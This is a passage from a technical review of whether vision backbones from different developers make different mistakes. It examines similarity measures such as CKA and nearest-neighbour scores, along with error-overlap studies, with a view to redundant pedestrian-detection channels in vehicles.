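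The experiment is weak evidence about that choice, because few of the 78 models resemble the backbones a maker would buy. Sixty were modest-sized convolutional networks, many of them trained on synthetic images, and another model had random weights. A network trained only on artificial textures will differ from CLIP for reasons that don't apply to a choice between CLIP and SigLIP. The other 17 were vision transformers, including DINO and CLIP models and some versions with extra training on ImageNet. If related models like these made up the top group, some of their similarity came from their common origin rather than their competence.

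No one seems to have published a retest of this trend with calibrated scores. Gröger and colleagues recalibrated the comparisons of language models with image and video models, but not the comparisons behind this trend. Calibration would probably change little, because chance barely raises mKNN scores. The choice of measure is a bigger concern, because the trend was weak when measured with CKA.

### Nearest neighbours among a million images

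Koepke and colleagues compared vision models with each other as a control for their experiment on images and text. They give Meta's DINOv2 and OpenAI's CLIP as an example of a pair whose mKNN stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in large galleries. However, their appendix shows that this range comes from two sizes of the language model OpenLLaMA, which scored 0.59 to 0.62, and two sizes of DINOv2, which scored 0.35 to 0.45. DINOv2 and CLIP scored lower than pairs from the same family.

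The similarity between DINOv2 and CLIP was still much more stable than the similarity between an image model and a language model. As the gallery grew from 1,024 items to a million, no pair of models of the same kind lost more than about half its score, while the score between an image model and a language model fell about fiftyfold.

These figures are for k = 1, so they give the share of images for which two models pick the same nearest neighbour. Two sizes of DINOv2 picked different neighbours for more than half of the images, even though one developer trained both on the same collection. So if backbones from two developers often pick different neighbours, a buyer can't attribute all the disagreement to the change of developer.

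Koepke and colleagues also calculated calibrated RSA scores on ImageNet photographs. Vision models from the same family scored about 0.95, while DINOv2 and DINOv3, which they describe as coming from different families, scored about 0.82. Meta developed both models and used DINOv2 to help select DINOv3's training images. The lower score therefore shows that one developer's models can change noticeably between generations, but it doesn't test vendor diversity.

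The choice of test images affected the scores about as much as the choice of models. When the gallery had one image from each ImageNet class, mKNN between vision models ranged from 0.48 to 0.68, with pairs from the same family at the top and pairs from different families or with small models at the bottom. With twenty images per class, the range was 0.73 to 0.82.

If a gallery contains twenty beagles, any competent model will fill a beagle's ten nearest neighbours with other beagles. If it contains only one, the neighbours have to be other animals or objects, and models differ more in which ones they place closest. Similarly, a collection with thousands of ordinary pedestrians could make almost any two good backbones look alike, even if they place an unusual pedestrian near completely different images.

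### Training objective and developer

The broadest comparison of vision models is by Ciernik and colleagues, in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They calculated linear CKA for every pair of 64 models on each of 23 image datasets. The models had between 12 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

| Training objective | Models | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Match images with captions | 14 | OpenAI, Google, Kakao Brain, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and open models trained on LAION |
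| Learn from images alone | 20 | 17 use methods developed by Meta researchers and their collaborators |
| Classify labelled images | 30 | Google, Meta, Microsoft and others |

Ciernik and colleagues drew maps that place similar models close together, one each for ImageNet, a set of flower photographs and a set of tissue images. On all three maps, the caption-trained models formed one cluster and most of the self-supervised models formed another. The models did not cluster visibly by architecture or size. The caption-trained models were the most alike, and the researchers conclude that this holds whatever their training data or architecture.

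Two developers' models with the same training objective may therefore be more alike than one developer's models with different objectives. In the study, Google's SigLIP fell in the same cluster as OpenAI's CLIP, while Google's vision transformers trained on labelled images did not. The self-supervised models were also less alike than the caption-trained ones, even though most of the self-supervised models were built with one developer's methods and the caption-trained models came from several developers.

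It is harder to say how much more alike SigLIP and CLIP are than two of Google's models, because Ciernik and colleagues present the scores for individual pairs as colours in a heat map. They also warn that training objective and training data overlap heavily in their collection. Only caption-trained models were trained on the largest datasets, and no caption-trained model was trained on ImageNet alone, so some of the clustering could come from the data rather than the objective.

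The caption-trained models also have less varied origins than the number of developers suggests. Three of the fourteen are OpenAI's CLIP models, and five were trained on LAION images that CLIP had helped to filter. Another four are EVA models, which started from weights trained to imitate CLIP. Only Kakao Brain's model and SigLIP fall outside these groups. Twelve of the fourteen are also vision transformers, so the claim that architecture makes no difference rests on two convolutional networks. Captions may well make models alike, but comparing these models can't fully separate that effect from CLIP's influence.

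Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of models in which both did well on ImageNet but their representations were dissimilar. This suggests that a maker can sometimes find two strong backbones that differ, despite the trend among the 78 models.

*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) compares two image encoders that differ in both developer and objective, Meta's DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder. It measures the similarity of two items by the cosine of the angle between their features, then compares the cosines from different models for the same pairs of items. The typical relative difference was 10.9 between DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder, but only 2.9 between CLIP's image encoder and its text encoder. By this measure, the two image models were further apart than an image model and a text model that had trained together. However, because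 the measure compares the cosines themselves, two models can score as different merely because one has a wider range of cosines.

### How the test images change the comparison

Ciernik and colleagues also tested whether models that are alike on one dataset are alike on another. For each pair of datasets, they correlated the model pairs' CKA scores on one dataset with their scores on the other. The average correlation was 0.756, so model pairs that are more alike on one dataset tend to be more alike on another, but with many exceptions.

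Caption-trained models were the most alike group on everyday photographs, while a group of self-supervised models was the most alike on satellite and tissue images. Many supervised models were similar on photographs of pets but not on ImageNet. Photographs of aircraft and two kinds of medical image gave similarity rankings unlike those from almost any other dataset.

Ciernik and colleagues suggest that models trained with captions or labels learn features tied to the categories they were taught, and that these features transfer poorly to images outside those categories. Self-supervised models have no such categories to fit. If this is right, two caption-trained backbones that are similar on web photographs may be less similar on thermal images or images of snow-covered roads. That lower similarity would not necessarily mean that either backbone represents the scene well.

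Mid-range scores varied more between datasets than very high or very low ones. A mid-range CKA on ordinary photographs is therefore the least informative result a supplier could offer, because the score on the maker's own images could be much higher or lower.

This dependence on the images is a problem for small comparisons. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) compares models including DINOv2, CLIP and BLIP, another caption-trained model, on 5,000 enlarged pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. The results from 23 datasets cast doubt on the paper's justification for this choice, which is that CKA depends relatively little on the kind of input. Scores on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence of how alike the same models would be on street images.

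### Rotating one backbone's features into another's

A similarity score shows how far two models agree about the relations among images, but not whether one model's features can be converted into the other's. Gupta and Kansal (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, looked for such a conversion between caption-trained models that had been trained separately, including OpenAI's CLIP, Google's SigLIP and Meta's FLAVA. They found that a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, works approximately:

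features in model B ≈ Q · features in model A

Q is the rotation matrix, and the formula applies after a constant shift that corrects for the difference between the models' average features. The two models were trained separately, yet a single Q works for images in general. Gupta and Kansal also prove that if two models agree on how well a small set of images matches a small set of captions, one Q must relate the models, and the same Q also converts their text features.

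This matters for redundancy because the simplest readouts are linear, meaning they multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. If the formula held exactly, every linear readout on backbone B would have an equivalent on backbone A that made the same decision on every image. A differently trained readout on backbone A could then provide anything that the second developer's backbone would add.

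The formula is only approximate, so any diversity between the two backbones must come from what the rotation fails to match. Koepke and colleagues also caution that researchers have shown several results of this kind only in restricted settings. The finding is still the closest thing to a comparison across developers, and it agrees with the clustering of caption-trained models.

### Concepts that only some models have

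*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for both similarities and differences between three models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer (ViT). A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's features down into a large set of concepts, only a few of which are active for any one image. The paper trains a single set of concepts for all three models at once. Some concepts were active in all three models, some in two and some in only one.

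As a check, the researchers also trained a separate autoencoder for each model and searched each one for the 1,000 most widely shared concepts. The average match, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. The researchers suggest that SigLIP learns concepts from captions that the other two lack. Captions are a more likely explanation for SigLIP's lower score than its having a different developer from DINOv2, given the clustering by objective.

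These differences could be useful if one model has a concept for something the other misses, such as a person partly hidden by an umbrella. But a concept that only one model has, such as the style of a product photograph, may be irrelevant to driving.

Most of these comparisons summarise each image as a single vector, but a channel that has to locate a pedestrian usually relies on separate features for each small patch of the image. *RADIO1D* (2026) examined these patch features in Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's DINOv3. In DINOv3, neighbouring patches have similar features, which change smoothly with the objects in the picture. SigLIP 2's patch features are much less spatially ordered, and three of its patch positions summarise the whole image.

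Two backbones could therefore agree on what a picture shows but organise the information about where things are quite differently. Their localisation errors might then differ too, although *RADIO1D* did not test this. Its results also suggest that backbones from different developers can't be assumed to differ. The patch features of a recent model in NVIDIA's RADIO series resemble DINOv3's, as expected, since RADIO models learn by imitating other developers' backbones.

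### Training on the same task

A vehicle maker trains a readout on top of each backbone, and this training may make the finished channels more alike than the backbones. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, provide some evidence from simulated control tasks, such as navigating a maze and pushing an object. They kept several backbones fixed and trained a predictor of the same design on each to predict the backbone's features in the next frame after a given action.

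Each predictor was compared with one built on a small DINOv2 model. In most tasks, the predictors for SigLIP and for MAE, a Meta model that learns to fill in hidden parts of images, became more like the DINOv2 predictor over ten rounds of training. Early in training, the predictors were usually less alike than their backbones, but their similarity then rose again, so they had not simply inherited it from the backbones. The similarity did not keep rising steadily with longer training.

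Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, using small trained adapters. In the maze, a combination of DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 100% for each original. In a harder navigation task, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 90% and 86% for the originals. When the first layers came from MAE in the harder task, the combination almost always failed. The predictors were partly interchangeable, to a degree that depended on the models and the task.

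The predictor for ResNet, an older convolutional network, stayed different from the others, but it was also much worse at some tasks. It succeeded in 26% of the pushing trials, compared with 90% for the predictor built on the small DINOv2 model. As with the 78 models, the most distinctive system would make a poor backup. These were simple simulations, but a maker who trains two readouts on the same driving task should at least compare the trained channels as well as the backbones.

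### Driving, medical and industrial images

No published study appears to measure how alike different developers' backbones are on complete street scenes. The closest evidence comes from Ciernik and colleagues, whose 23 datasets included GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. But these are close-ups of single signs, so they can't show whether two backbones represent a pedestrian between parked vans in the same way. There also seem to be no published comparisons on industrial inspection images.

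Medical imaging has received more attention. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) applies RSA to models made for microscope images of tissue. It also cites studies showing that several such models encode an image's source site clearly enough for a classifier to identify it from their features. Separately built models can therefore share a sensitivity to something irrelevant to the diagnosis. Similarly, two driving backbones might both respond to the make of camera or the look of a particular city, and fail together when it changes.

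None of these studies isolates the effect of changing the developer. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), for example, uses DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP 2, which come from three developers but also differ in objective and training data. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare backbones of similar size and quality, some with the same developer but different objectives and others with the same objective but different developers. To be useful to a vehicle maker, the comparison would also need to include road scenes, including rare ones.

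## Do models with similar representations make the same mistakes?

Even a careful comparison of backbones on road scenes would not settle whether the channels built on them fail together, because a similarity score reflects everything that varies in the features, while a channel's decision may depend on a small part of them. Two invented examples show that nearly identical models can make different mistakes and that almost unrelated models can make the same ones. Experiments on trained networks have found only a loose link between similarity and shared errors.

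### Two models that differ only where it matters

Suppose two backbones each produce two features per image. One describes the general scene, such as how open the street is, and accounts for 99% of the variance. The other accounts for the remaining 1%, and the readout uses only this feature to detect pedestrians. A positive value means "pedestrian" and a negative value means "no pedestrian".

Both backbones compute the same scene feature. Backbone A's pedestrian feature has the right sign in 99% of frames, but backbone B's is random noise. The scene feature is all they share, so the numerator of CKA is 0.99² = 0.9801. Each norm in the denominator is √(0.99² + 0.01²) = √0.9802, which gives

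CKA = 0.9801 / 0.9802 ≈ 0.9999

Of 10,000 test frames, half of which contain a pedestrian, channel A gets about 100 wrong. Channel B answers at random, so it gets about 5,000 wrong, including about 50 of the frames that A gets wrong. This is the overlap expected by chance, so κ is about 0.

The same thing can happen when both backbones are good. Suppose B's pedestrian feature, like A's, is right in 99% of frames, and their errors are unrelated. The two features then have a correlation of 0.96, and CKA is (0.9801 + 0.0001 × 0.96²)/0.9802, or about 0.99999. Both channels are wrong in about one frame in 10,000. If B's pedestrian feature were an exact copy of A's, both would be wrong in 100 frames in 10,000, and CKA would be 1. CKA therefore differs by less than 0.00001 between an excellent second channel and a useless one.

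### Two models that share only the decisive feature

Now let the backbones have the same pedestrian feature and unrelated scene features. Perhaps A's large feature follows the brightness of the street and B's follows the amount of traffic. Only the small feature contributes to the numerator, so

CKA = 0.01² / 0.9802 ≈ 0.0001

The backbones are almost entirely dissimilar by this measure. But the readouts use the same pedestrian feature, so both are wrong on the same 100 frames.

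| What the backbones share | Linear CKA | Frames both get wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene feature; B's pedestrian feature is noise | 0.9999 | about 50 | 0 |
| Scene feature; both pedestrian features are good, with unrelated errors | 0.99999 | about 1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian feature only | 0.0001 | 100 | 1 |

The examples with a shared scene feature prove that models with a high CKA don't necessarily make the same errors, and the example with a shared pedestrian feature proves that models with a low CKA don't necessarily make different ones. These examples don't show how often either case occurs with real backbones.

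Choosing another measure doesn't solve the problem. CCA ignores how much each feature varies, so the scene feature doesn't dominate it. But its average correlation is 0.5 whenever the models share one of the two features, whether that is the scene feature (because B's pedestrian feature is noise) or the pedestrian feature. We can't tell from the features alone which one the readout will use.

A stricter definition of similarity avoids the first problem. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar only if each contains all the information about the image that the other does. The pair with a CKA of 0.9999 does not meet this definition, since B's features contain no information about pedestrians. But two models can make the same errors without meeting it. The pair that shares only the pedestrian feature does not meet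 it either, because the scene features differ, yet its readouts are wrong on the same frames.

### What CKA measures about readouts

Linear CKA can be interpreted as the average agreement between linear readouts fitted on two models to the same random targets. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) considers a linear readout fitted on each model to reproduce a random target number for every image. It measures the readouts' agreement by multiplying their outputs image by image, adding up the products, and averaging the sum over many sets of random targets. After rescaling so that a model compared with itself scores 1, the result is exactly linear CKA, provided the fitting penalises only large weights. If the fitting penalises large outputs instead, the result is a version of CCA.

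The pedestrian feature had little effect on CKA because of the penalty on weights. A feature that varies little needs a large weight to affect the output, so a readout whose weights must stay small relies on the features that vary most. But a vehicle maker's readout can give a large weight to a feature that varies little if that improves its decisions.

CKA is also an average over all possible tasks, most of them meaningless. In the example where B's pedestrian feature is noise, the readouts' average agreement is 0.9999, but their agreement on the pedestrian task is zero. Harvey and colleagues also consider the task on which two models agree least. But with enough images, there is always some set of targets that neither model can reproduce at all, so this minimum is never above zero and is of little use. They also suggest fixing the task in advance, which is more useful here. An engineer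 could compare the outputs of two readouts trained for "pedestrian or not" on the vehicle's own frames.

Procrustes distance gives a somewhat stronger guarantee. If the distance, suitably scaled, is small, the readouts must also be similar on average. But when the differences between the representations are spread over many directions, the readouts can agree on average even though the distance is large.

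Ding and colleagues measured how much of a trained network's representation they could delete before these measures detected the change. They took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted the directions in which its features varied least. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different random starts. CKA passed that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, a classifier that judged whether sentences were positive or negative had dropped from 80% accuracy to 63%, where chance is 50%. Procrustes distance passed the threshold after they had deleted about 85%, when accuracy was 70%.

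### Do similar models perform equally well?

Ciernik and colleagues, in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether vision models with similar representations at least have similar accuracy. On each of 23 datasets, they compared the CKA of each pair of models with the pair's difference in accuracy.

On datasets that cover one kind of thing, such as flowers or pets, more similar models usually had closer accuracies, and the correlation was strong. It was also strong on datasets that test structure, such as textures, although there were few of these. It was weak on specialised images, such as tissue samples, and weakest on ImageNet.

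Ciernik and colleagues think that the difference comes from context. An ImageNet photograph of a boat usually contains water, so one network can identify the boat by its hull and another by the water. Two species of flower may differ only in a few details, which leaves fewer ways to tell them apart. They suspect that tightly cropped images are more like the flowers, because cropping removes the background. If so, CKA might be more informative for a channel that classifies cropped images of pedestrians than for one that processes the whole street scene, but they did not test street scenes.

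Two models can have similar accuracy and still make different mistakes. Weak models could also produce much of the correlation, since they tend to differ from good ones in both representation and accuracy. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, tests the measures separately against differences in accuracy and differences in individual predictions.

Similarity on clean images may not predict even differences in accuracy on harder images. Ding and colleagues trained 100 small networks of the same design from different random starts. They measured each network's similarity to the most accurate one on clean images, then compared this with the gap in accuracy on images with 19 kinds of corruption, including noise and changed contrast. The rank correlation was 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes distance, so similarity predicted almost nothing about the gap. Similarity that a supplier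 measures on ordinary photographs is probably just as poor a guide to how models' accuracy will differ in fog.

Similarity was a better predictor in one of the language tests. Among 100 models that started from the same BERT model, similarity on ordinary sentences correlated at about 0.5 with differences in accuracy on deliberately misleading ones. Accuracy on the misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, so there was much more variation to predict than among the image networks.

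### Do similar models make the same errors?

A more direct test compares the models' individual decisions. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, did this for 19 vision models on 17 sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. They trained a linear readout on each model to sort the images into 16 everyday categories. They compared the readouts' decisions using several measures, including κ, and averaged the results into one behavioural score for each pair of models.

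| Similarity measure | Correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.64 |
| RSA | 0.52 |
| Linear prediction of one model's features from the other's | 0.26 |
| CCA | 0.19 |

The high correlations for Procrustes distance and CKA suggest that similar models tend to make similar decisions, but these correlations may be inflated because the 19 models included untrained versions of four networks. An untrained network differs from a trained one in both its features and its decisions, so any measure that separates the two will correlate with behaviour. Procrustes distance and CKA were among the measures that separated them best. A vehicle maker chooses only among trained backbones, for which the correlation could be much lower.

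Representational similarity is more closely linked to shared mistakes when the comparison is restricted to the task. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) correlates, image by image, the values on which two models' classifiers base their decisions. Model pairs with a high correlation also tended to have a high κ. This is partly expected, because both numbers come from the classifiers' outputs, but it supports comparing what two channels compute for the task instead of all their features.

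None of these correlations shows that similar representations cause shared errors. In *Exploring new ways*, Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) tested this directly by training networks to have different representations. They trained a ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. They then trained a second ResNet34 with an added penalty at a chosen layer. The penalty was larger when a linear map could more accurately predict the second network's features from the first's.

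The penalty made the two networks' representations at intermediate layers almost completely dissimilar by CKA, but it had a smaller effect on their errors.

| | Trained independently | Forced apart |
|---|---|---|
| κ between the two networks | 0.52 | 0.44 to 0.46 |
| Accuracy of the second network | 94.7% | 94.3 to 94.6% |
| Accuracy of the pair combined | 95.4% | 95.5 to 95.7% |

At these error rates, the lower κ corresponds to a drop in the share of images both networks get wrong, from about 2.9% to about 2.6%. Representations therefore affect shared errors, but most of these errors remained after the similarity at the chosen layer had nearly disappeared.

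There are two likely reasons. The layers near the output stayed more alike, probably because they have to separate the same ten classes. Both networks also learned from the same images and labels, so some images would be hard for both regardless of their intermediate features. Wald and colleagues describe the drop in κ as slight, and it was generally smaller in groups of three to five networks.

Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons. In *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) measured which pixels most influenced each model's answer. They combined 14 models into all 364 possible groups of three and averaged each group's outputs. Groups whose members relied on more varied pixels tended to gain more accuracy over their best member. Groups whose members were more often right and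 wrong on different images tended to gain less, perhaps because weak models disagree with good ones most often. Like Littlewood and Miller, Rosales and colleagues stress that developing models independently is not enough to make their design choices different. Their test measured average accuracy, though, and did not count joint failures.

### Reading the same features differently

The readout can make two channels disagree even if their backbones are very similar. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found this in networks trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to an image. On ImageNet, networks with stronger training of this kind had more similar representations, but their predictions agreed less often. Earlier researchers had instead concluded that such networks are nearly interchangeable.

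More robust networks are usually less accurate, so they can disagree more often. But they agreed much less often than their accuracies allowed. Klabunde and colleagues then compared two networks' representations of images on which they agreed and images on which they disagreed. By three of four measures, the representations were more similar when the networks disagreed. By the fourth, which compares nearest neighbours, they were less similar, but by less than one neighbour.

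The features therefore did not seem to explain the disagreement. To test the classifiers, Klabunde and colleagues removed each network's final layer and trained a new linear layer on the same features. The new classifiers were less accurate, which would normally reduce agreement, yet they agreed with each other more often than the originals had.

A vehicle maker who takes two similar backbones and trains both readouts by the same recipe on the same data may lose some of the remaining diversity. Training the readouts differently could preserve more of it. However, the experiment measured only whether predictions matched, and disagreement helps a redundant system only if one of the channels is right.

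Fine-tuning, which adjusts the backbone's weights along with the readout, can create differences too. The 100 language models in Ding and colleagues' test started from the same backbone and learned from the same data, but with different random seeds. They performed about equally well on ordinary sentences but very differently on misleading ones. One developer's backbone can therefore produce channels with different weaknesses, although a channel with near-zero accuracy on hard inputs would be a poor backup.

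A readout can't recover information that its backbone has discarded. Suppose a backbone gives the same features to an empty gap between parked vans and to the same gap with a pedestrian in dark clothes. Any readout on that backbone must give both images the same answer. If the gap is empty 99 times out of 100, a readout trained to make as few errors as possible will report no pedestrian. If the backbones in both channels discard this information, both channels will miss the pedestrian, even if the developers trained them on different data.

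The maker could train one readout to report a pedestrian for every such gap. The vehicle would then detect the pedestrian, but it would also brake for 99 empty gaps. Different readouts can trade missed pedestrians for false alarms, but they can't distinguish the gap with a pedestrian from the empty ones. Fine-tuning can change what information the backbone keeps, so it might make the two distinguishable if the image contains enough information.

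### Language models that agree in representation and disagree in reasoning

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether language models that represent a problem similarly also reason about it similarly. They gave 16 models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. In several cases, they found high similarity that could not have come from shared reasoning.

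| More similar | CKA | Less similar | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 0.864 | Trained models | 0.612 |
| Problems that most models got wrong | 0.897 | Problems that most models got right | 0.830 |
| Pairs of models giving different answers | 0.951 | Pairs giving the same answer | 0.906 |
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 | Layers after the decision | 0.274 |

The untrained models, which had random weights, were more alike than the trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared architecture and that training makes them less alike. A likely explanation is that an untrained network's features still depend on the words in the problem, so two untrained networks can place the same problems close together.

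The scores are doubtful because Usama and Chang used raw CKA, which rises by chance when there are too few inputs. With 800 problems, two unrelated models with 2,048 random features each would score about 0.72. But nearest-neighbour scores, which chance barely affects, are also higher for untrained models (0.59) than for trained ones (0.44). The finding that untrained models are more alike therefore seems sound, though the size of the difference in CKA remains doubtful.

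Comparing nearest neighbours also showed that models were more alike on the problems most of them failed. Usama and Chang suggest that a model without a good way to solve a problem spreads its attention over the whole text, which produces generic features. The pattern reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

If vision backbones behaved like the language models did outside mathematics, they would be most alike on hard frames, where a second channel most needs to be different. But Bangachev and colleagues found that language models agreed less about rare words than about common ones. Hard problems and rare words differ, and neither result shows how alike vision backbones would be on an unusual pedestrian.

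The comparison of answers is less reliable because raw CKA tends to be higher for smaller groups of problems, and the number of problems on which two models agreed varied from pair to pair. This could explain some of the higher score on problems where the models' answers differed. Still, the test gave no evidence that representations were less similar on those problems.

The largest difference was between early and late layers. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The models were similar before that point and very different after it, with similarity falling by more than 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs. The early layers act roughly like a backbone and the late layers like a readout, so the result resembles what Klabunde and colleagues found in image networks.

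Models can also share information that they hardly use. A classifier trained to predict one model's correctness from its features was 66% accurate on other models' features, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed the directions the classifier relied on, only 1.5 to 5.5% of the models' answers changed. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* warns that similarity measures in general can pick up information that networks hardly use, and recommends disabling groups of units to find which ones a network depends on.

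Usama and Chang advise choosing models for a group by how differently they answer, especially on hard problems, rather than by low CKA. A vehicle maker would do this by comparing the trained channels' errors on difficult frames.

### When is similarity a useful warning?

Measuring similarity is most useful before any readouts have been built. A maker with ten candidate backbones has 45 possible pairs, and can compare them using only unlabelled images. If two backbones remain almost identical on the maker's own frames, including in directions with little variation, using both is probably not worth the cost of a second channel. A high CKA alone doesn't show that two backbones are this similar.

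A stronger test is to find the rotation that best maps backbone B's features onto backbone A's, then apply A's readout to the rotated features. If the readout makes the same errors on hard frames as with A's own features, B has added nothing to the readout's decisions on those frames. A readout trained for B might still do better, so the maker should try one before rejecting the pair. If a readout trained for B on the same data with the same recipe still makes the same errors, there is little reason to expect much diversity.

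A low CKA score doesn't show that two backbones will make different mistakes, so it should carry no weight in a safety argument. The backbones may represent traffic and brightness differently but share the feature that detects pedestrians. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, cautions that representational and functional similarity scores can't generally be expected to correlate. It adds that if two models behave differently, and their final layers don't account for it, their representations must differ at some layer.

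## Do vision backbones from different developers fail on the same images?

To look for shared mistakes without comparing features, an engineer can give two trained models the same labelled images and count those that both get wrong. Researchers have compared the errors of many image classifiers, but usually to study training methods rather than developers. The broadest studies, from 2021 and 2023, cover few of the backbones that a vehicle maker would consider now. Newer work is narrower and includes tests of weaknesses that several developers' models share, and tests of images deliberately altered to cause mistakes.

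### Errors diverge when training methods diverge

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image classifiers in pairs on ImageNet. Each pair consisted of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet labels, and a model that differed from it in random initialization, training settings, architecture, training objective or training data. Most comparisons used models with accuracies between 74 and 78%, so that a pair wouldn't look diverse just because one model was much worse.

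For each pair of models, the researchers measured the share of images that exactly one model got right. This share was lowest when the models differed only in random initialization, rose through that list of changes, and was highest for models trained on different data. The pairs with the highest shares tended to differ in both data and objective.

Given each model's error rate, the share of images that exactly one model gets right determines how often both fail. If each model is wrong on 24% of images, both are wrong on 24% minus half that share. So if exactly one is right on 20% of images, both are wrong on 14%. If the errors were independent, exactly one would be right on about 36% and both would be wrong on about 6%.

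ALIGN, which Google trained on captions, was the model that differed most from ResNet-50. ResNet-50 was 76.5% accurate and ALIGN 75.5%, but their combined predictions were 83.4% accurate. A combined prediction is seldom right when both models are wrong, so they can't both have failed on much more than 17% of images. If their errors were independent, both would fail on 5.8%. The actual figure could be well below 17%, because the combined prediction can also be wrong when only one model is wrong but that model is the more confident. A vehicle that brakes if either channel reports a pedestrian avoids that problem, because one channel's confident miss can't override the other's detection.

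The models also specialised, with a CLIP model doing better on human-made objects and ResNet-50 doing better on nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect this is because the two training sets were collected in very different ways. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the two methods had different difficulty functions.

This is good evidence that a different training method can produce different errors, but weaker evidence for vendor diversity. The main comparison always included ResNet-50, so it covers a buyer who adds a caption-trained model to a label-trained one, but not a buyer who adds Google's caption-trained model to OpenAI's.

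### What a weaker model can add

Before 2021, researchers had found that accurate classifiers rarely made mistakes that less accurate ones avoided, which implied that adding a weaker second model would help very little. Roth, Thede and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* on 466 randomly chosen pairs from 301 ImageNet models. Even when the weaker model was up to 20 percentage points less accurate, it was right and the better model wrong on about 2% of all images. With a network with random weights as the weaker model, the figure was about 0.03%.

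A gain of 2% is small for a redundant system. Suppose the better model is wrong on 15% of images and the weaker one on 35%. If the weaker model corrects the better one's errors on 2% of all images, both are still wrong on 13%, and the second channel cuts errors by a factor of only 1.15. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 5.3% of images, and the factor would be 2.9.

The images that one model got wrong and another got right also clustered in a few classes with related meanings, especially when the model that got them right was weak. These extra correct answers help a vehicle only if the classes matter for driving. For example, a model that adds correct answers only on dog breeds does not improve pedestrian detection.

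Roth and colleagues developed a method for transferring this extra knowledge from one trained model to another. It improved the receiving model in 92.5% of pairs, compared with 32.5% for the standard method. A developer could use such a method to transfer some knowledge from a competitor's model into its own, so an advantage that a buyer measures today may disappear with the next release.

### Failures on unfamiliar images

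Both of those studies mostly concern ordinary photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, studied how models handle images unlike anything in their training data. They point out that the blur, noise and bad weather used in older tests are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on the web, because the web is full of blurred and noisy pictures. They therefore invented six artificial distortions and tested 58 vision models on distorted photographs from 16 categories.

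The table gives the accuracy of four large models on three of the distortions. One distortion covers the photograph with geometric shapes, another covers it with small patches of other photographs, and the third makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker. All four models had further training on ImageNet.

| Backbone | Light and dark squares | Geometric shapes | Patches of other photographs |
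|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI | 98.6% | 55.4% | 22.4% |
| CLIP trained on LAION | 88.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% |
| EVA, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| BEiT v2, Microsoft | 70.2% | 11.8% | 43.8% |

The two CLIP models have similar weaknesses and fail on many of the same images. On the patched photographs, one is wrong on 77.6% of images and the other on 75.4%, so both must be wrong on at least 53% (77.6% + 75.4% − 100%).

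EVA and BEiT v2 look more useful together on the geometric shapes, where EVA is wrong on only 19% of images and BEiT v2 is barely better than guessing. Most of that benefit comes from EVA, though. Somewhere between 7% and 19% of the images fool both models, so adding BEiT v2 can at best reduce EVA's errors from 19% to 7%. Accuracy scores can therefore be enough to reject a pair, but not to show that it is good.

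Some of these failures come from gaps in the training data. When Li and colleagues trained one of the LAION models on images with the same distortions, its accuracy on the patched photographs rose from 24.6% to 67.4%. A vehicle maker can likewise train its channels on conditions missing from the web, if it anticipates them. Otherwise, both channels may have the same gap if their backbones' developers all relied on web images.

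### How much overlap is too much?

Repeated runs of the same model give some idea of how to read an overlap score between different models. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six vision–language models, which answer questions about images, three times each on the same images, in a task that required following paths through a picture. The κ between runs of one model ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V, with GPT-5.4 at 0.78. If two developers' models had a κ of 0.7 on this task, switching from one to the other would have changed the results only slightly more than running GPT-5.4 a second time.

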